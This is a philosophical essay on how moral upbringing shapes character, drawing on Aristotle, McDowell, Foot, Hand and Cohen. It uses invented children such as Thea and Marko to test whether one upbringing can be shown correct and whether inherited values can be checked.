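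Thea is four and has six figs, while her brother has none. Her father tells her it is fair to give her brother some. She believes this only because her father says so, and she mainly feels the loss of the figs. She hands over three to please her father. Aristotle notes that children start out fond of their parents and disposed to obey them, so her father can rely on her wish to please him before she has any better motive.

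Over the next few years, he has her share many other things, including toys, blankets and turns on a swing. He doesn't always tell her to divide them equally, because sometimes one child needs more. Burnyeat thinks learners pick up a general attitude from scattered cases like these, and that no set of rules could replace it. Thea starts to recognise new cases without help. When a cousin visits, she notices before anyone mentions it that he has nothing to eat.

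She also begins to enjoy sharing, which Burnyeat considers the crucial change. She is glad that her cousin has some figs too, and would feel uncomfortable eating in front of him without sharing. She shares even when no adult is watching, because she thinks it is fair. If she enjoyed only the praise, she would still be missing the that. Burnyeat argues that learning to enjoy just acts *because they are just* is the same as learning that they are worth doing for their own sake. Thea has now found out for herself that what her father told her was true. But JoJo enjoys torture, so pleasure can't show that an act is good. Thea's pleasure can be part of how she comes to know that sharing is fair only if sharing really is fair.

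Thea is not yet just in Aristotle's full sense. She can't explain why sharing is fair, and she may not know what to do when she has promised the same figs to two people. When she is older and more experienced, she can benefit from lectures like Aristotle's, which Burnyeat describes as a course in practical thinking for someone who already wants to be good. She would learn from them how justice fits with friendship, pleasure and the other parts of a good life. She could then correct some of what her father taught her, and she would have a more reflective motive for what she already does. If she became fully virtuous, what she enjoyed would no longer conflict with what she thought good, so nothing would tempt her more than the right action.

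A person who has fully learned to be good would have practical wisdom, the developed ability to see what a situation calls for and why. Aristotle thinks nobody can have practical wisdom without virtue of character, or full virtue of character without practical wisdom.

### Pleasure or pain

Burnyeat can point to several passages about pleasure. In Book II, chapter 3, Aristotle says we can tell someone's character from what gives them pleasure and pain. A man who gladly abstains from bodily pleasures is temperate, but if abstaining annoys him, he is self-indulgent. Aristotle agrees with Plato that the right education teaches people from childhood to enjoy and be pained by the right things. In Book I, he says people who love what is noble find virtuous actions pleasant.

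Curzer thinks these passages describe people who have already learned to be good, and that learners mostly don't enjoy acting well. Someone who loves money too much will not enjoy giving away the right amount, and someone who is too easily frightened will not enjoy standing his ground. Aristotle says in the last chapter of the work that a disciplined life will stop being painful once people get used to it, but something can stop being painful without becoming pleasant. When he discusses courage, he also admits that even virtuous people don't always enjoy exercising a virtue, except in so far as it achieves its end. For example, a brave soldier who is wounded defending a city that falls anyway may not enjoy fighting for it.

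Curzer also finds Burnyeat's account circular. To enjoy sharing *as just*, Thea must already value justice for its own sake, so her enjoyment can't be what first leads her to value it.

On Curzer's reading, Aristotle thinks that pain drives moral progress. Aristotle calls punishment "a kind of cure" and says that most people avoid doing wrong from fear of punishment, not because they think it is shameful. Curzer thinks some of these people gradually come to punish themselves by feeling ashamed. When someone then shows them that a particular act was wrong, they learn through shame which acts to avoid. At this point they know what is right and want to do it, but they often give in to temptation. The pain of regret leads them to form better habits, first of acting and then of feeling. They are ready to be taught the reasons only after they have formed these habits.

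Thea's father could begin by scolding her, and Curzer explains better than Burnyeat why a child shares before she enjoys it. But the most important step in Curzer's account, in which fear of punishment turns into shame, has little support in the text. Aristotle never says that this happens, and Curzer admits that his sequence of stages is somewhat speculative. Fear often doesn't turn into shame, as with the merchant who feared the courts for forty years.

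Curzer also sets too high a standard for the pleasure in Burnyeat's account when he says that a learner must enjoy the act overall. Thea could be both sorry about the figs and glad for her brother, and the gladness could teach her something even if the sorrow was stronger. The circularity is a more serious problem, because we still need to know how she could come to be glad for the right reason.

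### Shame

In *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good* (2021), Marta Jimenez tries to break the circle by arguing that children start with some love of the noble. If they wanted only sweets and praise at first, she argues, it would be a mystery how practice could make them want to be just. So learners must sometimes act for the sake of the noble before they are virtuous, though not yet reliably or with full understanding. She had already read Aristotle's reply to the puzzle this way in *Aristotle on Becoming Virtuous by Doing Virtuous Actions* (2016). On her reading, people become good lyre-players by playing *well*, and acting well includes having the right motive.

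In her book, Jimenez argues that shame develops this early love of the noble. Suppose Thea's father finds her eating the last figs in the pantry. She isn't afraid of him, but she blushes because she doesn't want to be someone who does that. Her shame turns her attention from the figs to her own character and makes her care what decent people think of it.

Jimenez finds her best evidence in Book III, where Aristotle discusses people who seem courageous but are not. He thinks the closest to real courage are citizens who stay at their posts because they would be ashamed to run away. On Jimenez's reading, these men aim at what is noble, whereas soldiers who stay only because they fear punishment do not. In the last chapter of Book X, Aristotle contrasts the many, who obey only fear, with young people who love what is noble and respond to argument. In Book IV, he says that shame suits the young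 but is not a virtue in adults, as we would expect if shame helped people learn to be good.

It is doubtful, however, that Aristotle thought children were born with a love of the noble. A reviewer of Jimenez's book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that, according to Book II, nature makes us able to acquire virtues but doesn't give us a head start. The reviewer adds that Aristotle never says shame *produces* a love of the noble, and that people might need to love the noble before they could feel this kind of shame. The reviewer for *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* asks which mental faculty could let a newborn tell the noble from the shameful. If there isn't one, children must learn the distinction at some point, and the sudden change Jimenez wants to avoid will have to happen then.

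Such changes may not be so mysterious. The second reviewer gives the example of a child whose parents force her to take piano lessons, and who eventually loves playing for its own sake. In *The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle*, Margaret Hampson similarly argues that learners don't need virtuous motives at the start, because practising virtuous actions lets them discover something that can change their motives. Curzer thinks comparisons with games and skills are misleading, since people often enjoy a game just because they have become good at it, whereas a stingy person can be able to give money away and still hate doing it. So Thea needs to discover what is good about sharing, not just get better at dividing figs.

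In her review of Jimenez's book (2022), Rachel Singpurwalla suggests how this might happen. She notes that in Book IX Aristotle says that people who pursue what is noble gratify their reason, which seems to count against shame as the source of their love for it. But Thea could start by wanting praise she deserves. This would lead her to think about what deserves praise, and as her reason developed, she would come to value fair actions whether or not anyone approved of them. Singpurwalla's proposal explains why Aristotle thinks shame is useful in the young but out of place in adults, and it doesn't require children to understand the noble from birth.

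The man of honour shows why it matters that people outgrow shame. His strong sense of shame stops him from making an apology that would save thousands of lives. Aristotle observes in Book I that honour depends on the people who give it, and that those who pursue it want wise people to honour them *for their virtue*. If the man wants to deserve his reputation, he can ask whether a wise person would respect him for letting so many people die. But shame will still keep him from apologising if he cares only about what his neighbours will say.

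### What experience adds

Someone can want to do the right thing and still get it wrong. A sister who wants to be fair could divide a meal into equal portions and leave her brother hungry after a day's wrestling. Aristotle says that if ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two is too little, it doesn't follow that the trainer should order six, which would be too much for a beginner and too little for a champion wrestler. The right amount depends on the person, and finding it takes practical wisdom.

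Jimenez (2019), in *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics*, argues that such judgement depends on experience (*empeiria*), which is different from good habits. Habits teach people what to aim at, and experience helps them recognise it in a particular situation and find a way to achieve it. Aristotle gives the example of someone who knows that light meat is healthy but not which meats are light. That person is less likely to make anyone healthy than someone who knows that poultry is healthy.

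Other interpreters, including McDowell, treat gaining experience as part of habituation. Jimenez replies that Aristotle gives young people's inexperience and their tendency to follow their passions as two separate reasons why they are poor students, joining them with a phrase meaning "and further". She also points out that some people have one without the other. In Book III, professional soldiers look braver than citizens because they know how to use their weapons and can tell which alarms are false. But they have learned from experience only how to deal with danger, not what is worth dying for, so when the enemy outnumbers them, they are the first to run, while the citizens stay and die.

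JoJo has a lot of experience in this sense. He knows what frightens people and how much pain they can bear, which makes him better at torturing them.

### Adults with a bad upbringing

If upbringing supplies the starting points, an argument about justice may mean nothing to an adult who never acquired them. In the last chapter of the *Ethics*, Aristotle compares a student's soul to soil that a farmer has to prepare before sowing. People who live by passion won't listen to an argument against what they are doing, and wouldn't understand it if they did. They have never tasted what is noble, so they don't know what it is like. Aristotle thinks it "hard, if not impossible" for argument to remove traits that have long been part of someone's character.

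Aristotle doesn't treat all such people alike, though. In Book I, he says that well-raised people have the starting points or can easily get them, and he is harsh only about those who neither have them nor can get them. An adult who has missed something but listens to good advice would be like the second man in Hesiod's poem. Weak-willed people, who know better but give in to temptation, are also curable, he says, because they regret what they do. He calls the self-indulgent incurable because they stand by their choices without regret.

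Aristotle recommends law for the many, who follow their pleasures and fear only punishment. Adults still need to practise good habits, so laws should cover the whole of life. The law can compel people in a way that a father usually can't, and Aristotle thinks people resent it less than they resent an individual who thwarts their impulses. The law can make the merchant pay his debts, but whether he could ever come to care about justice depends on what drives moral learning. If Curzer is right, fear of punishment can be the first step towards virtue, even for an adult. If learners need a sense of shame, fear may not be enough, since Aristotle says that the many don't naturally obey shame. On Burnyeat's account, the law can make the merchant do just things, but he would also have to begin to enjoy them because they were just.

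Aristotle mentions other people's proposal to banish the incurably bad, but doesn't clearly endorse it. He says that even when people have had every good influence, we should perhaps be content if they acquire "some tincture of virtue".

JoJo seems to belong with the incurable, because he has no regrets and is glad to be the person he is. The law can't be relied on to restrain or retrain him either, because Aristotle wants laws that come from practical wisdom, and in JoJo's country his father makes the laws.

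## What would make one moral upbringing the correct one

Aristotle explains how practice, pleasure and shame can give a child a settled character, but a child could acquire a terrible one in the same way. Suppose Marko is the son of the man who would let any number of people die before he apologised. When Marko is four, a neighbour's boy shoves him, and his father tells him to go back and shove the boy harder. Marko obeys to please his father. Over the years, he learns to hear an insult in a tone of voice, to answer it at once, and to feel ashamed if he lets one pass. He comes to enjoy standing up for his family even when nobody praises him. As an adult, he can explain why one remark called for a fight and another only for a cold look.

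Thea, whose father taught her to share her figs, went through much the same stages. She thinks Marko's father trained him to shed blood over words. Marko thinks Thea's father raised a woman who would give up her family's good name for a quiet life. They are equally grateful for their upbringings, and each plans to raise children the same way, so we can't use their gratitude to decide which upbringing was correct.

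### What a wise person would approve

Aristotle treats the person of practical wisdom as the measure of virtue, so an upbringing might be correct if it produces a character that such a person would approve of. But to use this standard, we have to find a wise person. Marko's family would name his great-uncle, who has judged forty quarrels and knows exactly what each insult deserves, while Thea's would name her grandmother, who has ended as many quarrels by persuading people to apologise. Each elder would approve of the child from their own family.

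We could choose between the two advisers if we already knew what living well consisted of. McDowell denies that we can know this separately. As deVries explains in his review of *The Engaged Intellect*, a collection of McDowell's essays, McDowell rejects the idea that wise people have a blueprint of the good life and work out how to build it. He thinks that having a correct conception of living well just *is* being able to read situations correctly. That leads to a circle:

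- A correct upbringing produces people who read situations correctly.
- Reading a situation correctly means reading it as a wise person would.
- A wise person is someone whose upbringing was correct and who learned its lessons fully.

Each statement could be true, and together they might help someone who already trusts some of her own judgements to understand what wisdom is. But Marko can accept all three and conclude that his great-uncle is wise.

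Schuringa (2022), in *Second Nature, Phronēsis, and Ethical Outlooks*, traces part of the difficulty to McDowell's use of "second nature" for two different things that a person can acquire, practical wisdom and the ethical outlook of a particular culture. Outlooks have rivals, as Marko's and Thea's do, but Schuringa argues that practical wisdom has none, because it is the unity of all the virtues. On his view, it stays the same while outlooks vary, and it can survive the collapse of an outlook, as it seems to have done when the Crow could no longer live as warriors.

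So both families could include wise people, each working within a different outlook. We can still look for missing virtues, because on Schuringa's view a person who lacks one virtue also lacks practical wisdom. If Marko is brave and loyal but never merciful, he isn't wise. His great-uncle will answer that mercy towards people who insult you is a weakness, so we also need a way to decide which traits are virtues.

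### What humans need in order to live well

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot looks for a way to decide this that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. She starts with how we evaluate plants and animals. As Levy (2009) explains, we work out how a species maintains itself and reproduces, and then ask what part a feature plays in that way of life. Deer escape predators by running, so a slow deer is defective. It is still defective even if a fast deer happens to run into a trap while the slow one survives, because the judgement concerns the role speed plays in the life of deer in general.

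An animal can also be defective in a way that harms only others. Honeybees dance to tell each other where to find food, and there is something wrong with a bee that doesn't dance, even if it eats as well as the rest. The same is true of a wolf that eats the pack's kill without joining the hunt.

Foot thinks we can evaluate human character in a similar way. People need to be able to rely on each other, for example, so someone who breaks promises whenever it suits him has a defect. Foot doesn't reduce living well to survival and reproduction. Hendley (2009), in *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons*, finds her rather vague about what else it includes, and turns to a list by Rosalind Hursthouse, who defends a similar theory. For social animals, Hursthouse gives four ends:

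- the survival of the individual
- the continuance of the species
- characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain
- the good functioning of the social group

Thea can therefore point out, without relying on her own upbringing, that feuds kill young men, keep families indoors and stop neighbours from working together. Marko's father could reply that there are no police in the hills, and that thieves leave a family alone if they know it takes revenge. They can settle part of this dispute by counting stolen sheep and deaths from feuds. If a court opened in the valley and thieves began to fear it, his argument for revenge would be much weaker.

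But some disputes would remain after the counting. A feud can bind a family together while it ruins the village, and Hursthouse's list doesn't specify whether the "social group" is the family, the village or everyone. Chrisoula Andreou, whose objection Hendley discusses, thinks it reasonable to assume, unless we learn otherwise, that being a "mixed moral type", decent in most situations and ruthless in a few, is naturally sound. If such people get on well, facts about human life won't show that parents should raise thoroughly good children. Her objection is about what is normal for human beings, so we can't dismiss it as an exception, as we could one ruthless man who prospered or one heavy smoker who lived to ninety.

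### The wolf that asks why he should hunt

McDowell raises a more basic objection in "Two Sorts of Naturalism," which he wrote before Foot published her book but after she had begun to defend the view. He imagines a wolf that can reason. Wolves need to hunt together, but this one can consider lying in the shade until the others have killed something. If we tell him that wolves need to cooperate, he can agree and point out that the pack will manage without him today. A truth about what wolves need doesn't imply that *he* needs to hunt, and even if it did, he could still ask whether to do what his nature calls for.

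McDowell isn't recommending that the wolf stay in the shade. The wolf might come to see pulling his weight as admirable, which would give him a reason to hunt. But he would see it that way because he had acquired a sense of what is admirable, which the facts about wolves would not have given him.

*The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve, 2009) sets out Foot's view that recognising moral reasons and acting on them is part of practical rationality. For Foot, someone who understands this and still asks why he should act on moral reasons is asking why he should do what is rational, which is "to ask for a reason where reasons must a priori come to an end".

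In *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, Hlobil and Nieswandt defend Foot against the related complaint that nobody has to care about being a non-defective human being. They argue that she never claims we have an obligation to be good human beings, and so doesn't derive our other obligations from it. She can tell Marko to apologise because people will otherwise die, without having to add that it would make him a better specimen of his species.

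This is a much better reason to give Marko, but he already knows that people will die. Natural goodness was supposed to show that he gives their deaths too little weight, but it does so only if Foot is right that a human being who reasons well would give them more. The wolf's question also comes up for parents, since a father could accept that people need honest neighbours and still prefer his own child to be a clever cheat.

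Hendley thinks McDowell's and Foot's accounts each need the other. Facts about how a species lives may not give McDowell's wolf a reason to hunt, but facts about human life can reassure people who already value honesty that it isn't an arbitrary custom. On this view, Thea's sense of fairness comes from her upbringing, and what she learns about human needs gives her more grounds to trust it. Marko could look for the same reassurance about his own values, but he might not find it if more people had died than sheep had been stolen.

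### Repairing an outlook from within

McDowell's own standard is whether an outlook can withstand criticism from people who hold it. He compares them to sailors repairing a boat at sea, an image from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath. The sailors can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it.

deVries explains how McDowell applies this to Aristotle's distinction between knowing that an act is noble and knowing why. People come to know why by seeing how their separate judgements fit together into a coherent way of living. If two judgements conflict, they may have to give up either one. Aristotle doesn't seem to have thought that reflection could overturn what people learned from a good upbringing, so McDowell amends him to allow it.

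Marko could begin such a repair without Thea's help. His father taught him to answer every insult and also to protect his family. Suppose his younger brother dies in a feud that began with a joke about a horse. Marko may decide that a joke isn't an insult, or that a man who starts a feud over one has failed to protect his family. After more deaths, he might conclude that apologising sometimes takes more courage than fighting. He would have changed a great deal by relying on things his father taught him.

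Sabina Lovibond develops McDowell's view of upbringing in *Ethical Formation* (2002). She thinks the upbringing that gives people their community's values also gives them the ability to criticise those values. This is plausible, because a child who learns to use the word "fair" can soon complain that her father is being unfair.

However, Marko could also resolve the conflict the other way, by deciding that his brother died well and that the family must avenge him. This would fit the rest of his beliefs at least as neatly, so a bad outlook can survive criticism from within. *Unbounded Naturalism* raises a broader objection to McDowell, that an upbringing that gives people a particular set of concepts leaves them little room to reflect critically on how they see the world. For example, if Marko's only word for a man who walks away from a fight is "coward", he will struggle to ask whether walking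 away might be wise.

An example from Hendley shows how little criticizing a practice from within can establish. In the 2009 Super Bowl, a player ran most of the length of the field out of bounds before tackling an opponent, and the rules of American football allowed it. Fans of the tackled player's team complained about the rules while accepting the rest of the game, as Neurath's image suggests. So people can improve a practice from within even when it is only a game they might have played differently or not at all.

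Whether an outlook survives criticism depends partly on who gets to criticise it. An outlook that nobody dares to question hasn't been tested. The dictator's courtiers have never had to answer the prisoners, and Marko's family has never asked the widows on the other side of the feud what they think. If the people who hold an outlook had to answer those it harms, many bad outlooks would be much less likely to survive. But Marko may not think he owes the widows an answer, so we would be adding this requirement from outside his outlook.

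### Truths that don't depend on upbringing

Value realists can explain how an outlook could survive every criticism and still be mistaken. For them, a correct upbringing makes people responsive to truths about value that don't depend on how anyone was brought up. Marko and Thea might both be wrong. Their families have always eaten lamb at feasts, and neither has met anyone who objected. If killing animals for food is wrong, as some philosophers believe, both upbringings left them unable to see it.

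This is an account of what would make an upbringing correct, but it doesn't give parents another way to find out whether theirs is. Two people whose clocks disagree can look for a third clock, but Marko and Thea can only consult more people who also learned their values from someone. McDowell goes further and thinks that trying to judge from outside every historical outlook undermines the idea of getting things right. deVries observes that McDowell sets a rather low threshold for realism by asking only that an outlook stand up to reflection.

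Cora Diamond rejects even the kind of moral realism that Lovibond defends. According to Burleigh (2025), in *Ethics in a Realistic Spirit*, she considers it a philosophical fantasy that ethics is *about* something in the way a science is. If she is right, Thea could give excellent reasons against feuding without describing any special realm of facts.

Belief in independent moral truths might affect how parents treat disagreement. If Thea's daughter announces at twelve that she won't eat lamb, Thea can take seriously the possibility that her daughter has seen something the rest of the family missed. A constructivist mother could do this too, because her daughter might have noticed what follows from the kindness they both value. The two mothers would differ only if the girl's view didn't follow from anything the family valued, because the constructivist would then have no grounds for thinking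 it was true for the rest of them.

### Entering reason through habit

Whatever standard they use, parents have to start before their child can assess it. The British philosopher of education R. S. Peters called this the paradox of moral education in a 1963 paper, which he reprinted as *Reason and Habit* (1974). He wanted adults who think for themselves about how to live. But small children can't yet follow moral reasons, so their parents have to give them habits first. Peters wrote that children have to enter "the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". The difficulty is that those habits might prevent them from reasoning later.

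Harðarson (2021), in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*, points out that the paradox of moral education isn't a logical paradox. He thinks it is a real difficulty for followers of Aristotle, because Aristotle never explained in detail how habits could lead to autonomy, the ability to govern one's life by one's own thinking.

Vigani, in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, replies that it is a misunderstanding of Aristotle to think that forming habits must conflict with becoming intelligent and reflective. She argues that forming habits is part of how virtuous people come to see the world correctly. For example, a doctor who always asks about allergies is more likely to notice a reason not to prescribe a drug.

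Vigani is right that habits can help people think, but not all habits do. Thea's father trained her to look round for anyone who had nothing to eat, while Marko's father trained him to strike before he could wonder whether the other boy meant any offence. So parents can ask whether a habit makes their child notice more about a situation or respond before noticing much. This question won't settle every disagreement, because Marko also notices slights that Thea misses.

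Peters tried to separate how people think about morality from the particular rules they learn. Cuypers (2014) explains that Peters believed anyone who uses practical reason presupposes some general principles, including impartiality, freedom, respect for persons and considering people's interests. On this view, more specific rules can vary between cultures, and parents may teach local customs about greetings or inheritance as long as children also learn the principles they need to criticise those customs. But this view isn't neutral between our two families, because Marko was taught to put his family first and would deny that he presupposes impartiality whenever he thinks about what to do.

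### When teaching becomes indoctrination

Peters's paradox makes it important to distinguish education from indoctrination. *On Justification in Moral Education* (Prendergast, 2025) compares two philosophers who draw the line in different places. John White thinks teachers indoctrinate when they intentionally try to stop pupils from reflecting on a belief, for example by keeping them away from sceptics, controlling what they read or making the teacher seem infallible. Michael Hand thinks teachers indoctrinate when they pass on a belief in a way that doesn't depend on evidence or argument, so that evidence and argument won't easily change it later.

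JoJo's father indoctrinates him on either definition if he keeps out every foreign visitor who might object to torture. Marko's father is a harder case because he has never tried to stop Marko from thinking, and it hasn't occurred to him that anyone could doubt the family's code. On White's definition, then, he doesn't indoctrinate Marko. Yet no argument could easily change Marko's belief that he must answer insults, because no argument produced it. Hand's definition covers this case better, though it is a strict standard for Thea's father, who told a four-year-old that sharing was fair and expected her to believe it. He would have to give her reasons once she was old enough to understand them.

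Hand allows parents to shape behaviour and feelings much more freely than beliefs. In *Moral education and the justification of basic moral standards* (2019), he lists five methods of moral formation: telling children what to do, rewarding them when they do it, punishing them when they don't, setting an example, and reacting visibly to what other people do. Marko's and Thea's fathers both use all five. Clayton and Stevens, in *The Poverty of Contractarian Moral Education*, ask why it should be acceptable to shape a child's desires, but not her beliefs, without giving her reasons. If the purpose of morality is to keep the peace, as they take Hand to think, indoctrinating everyone might sometimes do this better than argument.

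Hand replies that indoctrination is a serious harm because it damages children's ability to think for themselves, and that people can't live together without a rule against harming each other. He adds that indoctrinating children defeats the purpose of educating them. These arguments explain why children should be able to question their beliefs, but a desire can be just as hard to question. If Marko feels sick with shame whenever he considers apologising, he may never examine his belief that he shouldn't.

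### Which standards Hand would teach as binding

Hand's *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018) tries to show how parents and teachers can pass on moral standards without indoctrinating children. Hand begins with three claims that are hard to reconcile: moral education aims to make children accept moral standards and believe they are justified; reasonable people disagree about which standards are justified and why; and teaching something as justified when reasonable people disagree about it is indoctrination.

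He responds that the disagreement doesn't extend to every standard, and he divides standards into three groups. He says teachers should teach a standard as binding if there is a decisive argument for it. If the arguments leave the matter open, they should present both sides and let pupils decide for themselves. If a standard, such as a ban on masturbation, has no good argument behind it, they may teach that it is unjustified.

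The duty to keep promises belongs to the first group. Hand argues that people everywhere are vulnerable to each other, care about others but not reliably or equally, and have limited resources. These circumstances make groups prone to conflict and failures of cooperation, which he calls the *problem of sociality*. People can reduce the problem if nearly everyone commits to certain rules, expects others to follow them, and supports penalties for those who don't.

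Suppose Thea and a neighbour can each harvest 60 sacks of grain alone, or 100 with the other's help. Helping takes effort worth 10 sacks to the helper. Thea's grain ripens first, so the neighbour helps her in return for a promise to help him next week. If she keeps the promise, they each end up with 90. If she breaks it, she has 100 and he has 50, which is 10 fewer than if he had worked alone. Self-interest gives her a reason to break it, and she may not like him enough to resist. Knowing this, he may refuse to help, and then they each get 60. If they both belong to a community where people keep promises and penalise those who don't, he can trust her enough to help. The example also shows why Hand thinks nearly everyone has to accept the rule, since someone who keeps promises among cheats does worse than the cheats.

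In Hand's view, a ban on smacking children doesn't pass the test. He describes both sides in *In defence of rational moral education* (2019). Smacking is an act of violence intended to cause pain, and morality is supposed to protect people from most such acts. But parents who smack usually mean to teach their children something, and he thinks it is neither obvious nor established that smacking fails to do so. He would therefore have teachers discuss the ban without telling pupils it is justified.

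Doret de Ruyter objected that research had already shown smacking to be ineffective, citing Elizabeth Gershoff's 2002 review. Hand answered that Gershoff herself reported that the profession was divided, and that she gave particular weight to a study in which parents kept daily diaries of how they disciplined their children. That study found that reasoning worked well when parents backed it up with punishment. Research at least seventeen years old is a weak basis for calling the question open in 2019. Hand accepts that better evidence could move the ban on smacking into the first group without threatening his theory.

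Hand's test gives a clearer answer in Marko's case than the appeal to a wise person did. A rule requiring people to answer every insult with force creates the conflicts that moral rules are supposed to prevent. Where courts can protect people, it is hard to justify teaching that rule as binding. Where there are no courts, Marko's father can argue that revenge deters thieves, but that would justify punishing theft, not fighting over a joke about a horse.

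### Whether Hand's test is as decisive as he claims

David Aldridge points out that teenagers often raise the objections Hand is trying to answer. A pupil may agree that everyone is better off when people keep promises and then ask why *she* shouldn't break hers if nobody will find out. She is asking the rational wolf's question. Hand replies that most people have some sympathy for others, and that societies would soon collapse if they didn't. But she can accept both claims and still want to be the exception. Aldridge concludes that teachers might do better to cultivate her sympathy. Hand is happy for them to do that too, but not in place of moral argument.

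John Tillson asks whether the argument protects people outside the group. A society could keep slaves or abuse foreigners and still be peaceful and productive for everyone else. Hand replies that this could happen only if human beings were different, because nobody can hold others down indefinitely and people aren't generally indifferent to suffering. His reply is too optimistic, since JoJo's father needs to hold his prisoners down only for as long as he lives, and slave-owning societies lasted for centuries. Clayton and Stevens raise a similar problem about people in the distant future, who can't help or threaten anyone alive today. Hand concedes that rules which benefit only them would need some other justification, and says he would happily accept a sound one.

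Clayton and Stevens also doubt that Hand's argument meets his own standard. He derives moral rules from people's shared interest in cooperating, an approach called *contractarianism*, which many of the best-known moral philosophers of the last fifty years have rejected. Hand replies that he claims only that one contractarian argument justifies some basic rules, not that contractarianism explains all of morality. A philosopher who rejects the general theory might accept this narrower claim. The reply works well for promises but less well for fairness, since people who agree that they should treat others fairly may disagree about what they owe to someone who can offer nothing in return.

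*Directive teaching in the community of moral inquiry* (2020) raises the further worry that arguments we consider decisive may look like rationalisations to people from other societies, or to our great-grandparents. Marko's great-uncle might say the harvest story only shows how farmers think, but he would still have to explain how his family could bring in its own harvest without relying on anyone's word.

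White thinks parents can give children a simpler reason. In his example, a three-year-old pushes over his little sister, and their mother tells him that he has hurt her and should give her a cuddle. This gives him a reason not to push people, and he doesn't need a theory about why pain matters. Prendergast defends this by pointing out that teachers don't have to explain the metaphysics of numbers before they teach arithmetic, and nobody accuses them of indoctrination. She concludes that teachers can offer children several kinds of reason for the basic moral standards.

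White's account fits the way children learn better than Hand's argument does. It also does more for people whom nobody needs to cooperate with, such as foreigners and prisoners, because they can be hurt like anyone else. But Marko's father would have told Jason that Alice should learn to push back. White also admits that he can't argue for caring about other people's wellbeing, which he treats as basic, so Hand's argument has more to offer a person who doesn't already care.

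### Training character without taking away choice

Many schools now try to develop traits such as courage, honesty and compassion as well as teaching rules. Critics of this *character education* worry that it shapes what children want before they can decide whether to want it. Its defenders can reply that a child left alone will also acquire a character from influences she didn't choose, such as friends, advertisements and luck. It is more useful to ask if she will be able to change her mind about the traits her school has encouraged.

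Laura D'Olimpio argues that Hand neglects the virtues, and that children who can explain why a rule is justified may still feel no inclination to follow it. Hand answers that his five methods of formation are meant to supply that inclination. He also supports teaching virtues such as courage, patience and temperance, but sees them as ways of managing fear, frustration and appetite. Since everyone's life goes better with these abilities, he sees nothing wrong with telling children that the virtues are justified.

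Patience may be as uncontroversial as this suggests, but courage isn't. Hand describes a courageous person as someone who feels fear in proportion, and people disagree about what deserves to be feared. Marko's father thinks a man should fear disgrace more than death. Two schools could both teach courage and praise opposite behaviour, so teachers can't avoid the dispute about values by teaching virtues instead of rules. They could at least discuss acts that some people call brave and others call reckless, so pupils can see that the word doesn't settle the matter.

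### Where the four standards agree

All four standards require more than obedience. A wise person, a good human being in Foot's sense, a critic of her own tradition and someone responsive to independent truths about value must all recognise reasons in situations their parents never mentioned, and care about those reasons as well as be able to state them. Under all four standards, parents may begin training before a child can follow an argument, and a grown child's gratitude doesn't prove that the training was right.

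Marko meets most of these requirements. He handles new cases well, feels strongly about them and can explain his judgements. He does worst at responding to reasons against his own code, because his father taught him to feel ashamed of hesitating. Parents who aren't sure which standard is correct have good reason not to teach this shame, since a child who can't bear to hesitate will find it hard to correct any mistakes they pass on.

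The standards lead to different verdicts on a prosperous, harmonious community that treats outsiders cruelly. Foot can condemn the way it raises children only if living well as a human being includes some concern for outsiders. The result of McDowell's test depends on whether anything the members already value would turn them against the cruelty, and on whether they ever listen to the outsiders. A realist can say that the upbringing is wrong even if it passes both tests, but she has to rely on her own judgement that the cruelty is wrong, and the members will reply that she learned that judgement from her parents.

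## Whether people can check the values they were brought up with

A person may hold her values only because her parents taught them to her. This doesn't show that the values are wrong, since parents also teach children that fire burns. But it would be worrying if she had no way to check what she had learned. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had this worry about politics and religion, and then found that it also applied to a dry theory he had learned as a student.

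### Cohen's choice between Oxford and Harvard

In 1961, Cohen could do his graduate work at either Harvard or Oxford. He writes in *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000) that he chose Oxford because moving from Montreal to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. At Oxford, he learned to distinguish analytic truths, which are true because of what the words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic truths, which also depend on what the world is like. In his second year, he read an attack on this distinction by Harvard's W. V. Quine. He worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided that they failed.

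Cohen later noticed that most people of his generation who had studied at Harvard rejected the distinction. He couldn't believe this was an accident. In some sense, then, he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and going to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

He doesn't mean that either group believed without thinking. Both had arguments and had reflected on them, but where they studied seemed to explain why they reached different conclusions. Cohen turns this into a general argument:

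1. It isn't rational to believe something rather than a rival view if you know that you lack good reason to prefer it.
2. You lack good reason to prefer it if you can't justifiably believe that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival view.
3. Many people who still believe what they were brought up to believe can see that their grounds are no better than those of people with a different upbringing.
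4. Therefore their beliefs are irrational.

Cohen isn't sure that this argument is sound, but he finds it hard to say what is wrong with it. He rejects the reply that Oxford taught a deeper case for the distinction than outsiders knew, because he could be fairly sure that Harvard taught an equally deep case against it. He also doesn't think people can solve the problem by giving up religion and politics, since the distinction belongs to neither. He exempts some beliefs, however. A person brought up to believe that the earth is round can admit that he might have grown up believing it was flat and still keep his belief, because his grounds for it are now overwhelming.

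Cohen also applies the argument to his own values. He grew up in a communist family and remained a strict egalitarian. He says he would lose some confidence in his view if he discovered an identical twin who was raised in a middle-of-the-road home and was untroubled by moderate inequality, even if the twin had no new arguments. He thinks an imaginary twin should trouble him just as much, as long as the story is realistic.

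Thea and Marko can tell this story about themselves. If a nurse had swapped them at birth, Thea would probably have grown up answering insults with her fists. They are worse off than the philosophy students in one respect. Both universities taught logic, so Cohen could assess Quine's article with skills he shared with his opponents. But Marko and Thea have to judge whether an insult matters more than a broken nose, and each learned how to judge this from the upbringing they want to check.

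### When the origin of a belief counts against it

Boot, in an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, argues that Cohen's argument is fallacious. The argument is suspicious partly because it moves from what *caused* a belief to how good the grounds for it are. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with a case where part of the cause of a belief is also a good reason for it. He believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen.

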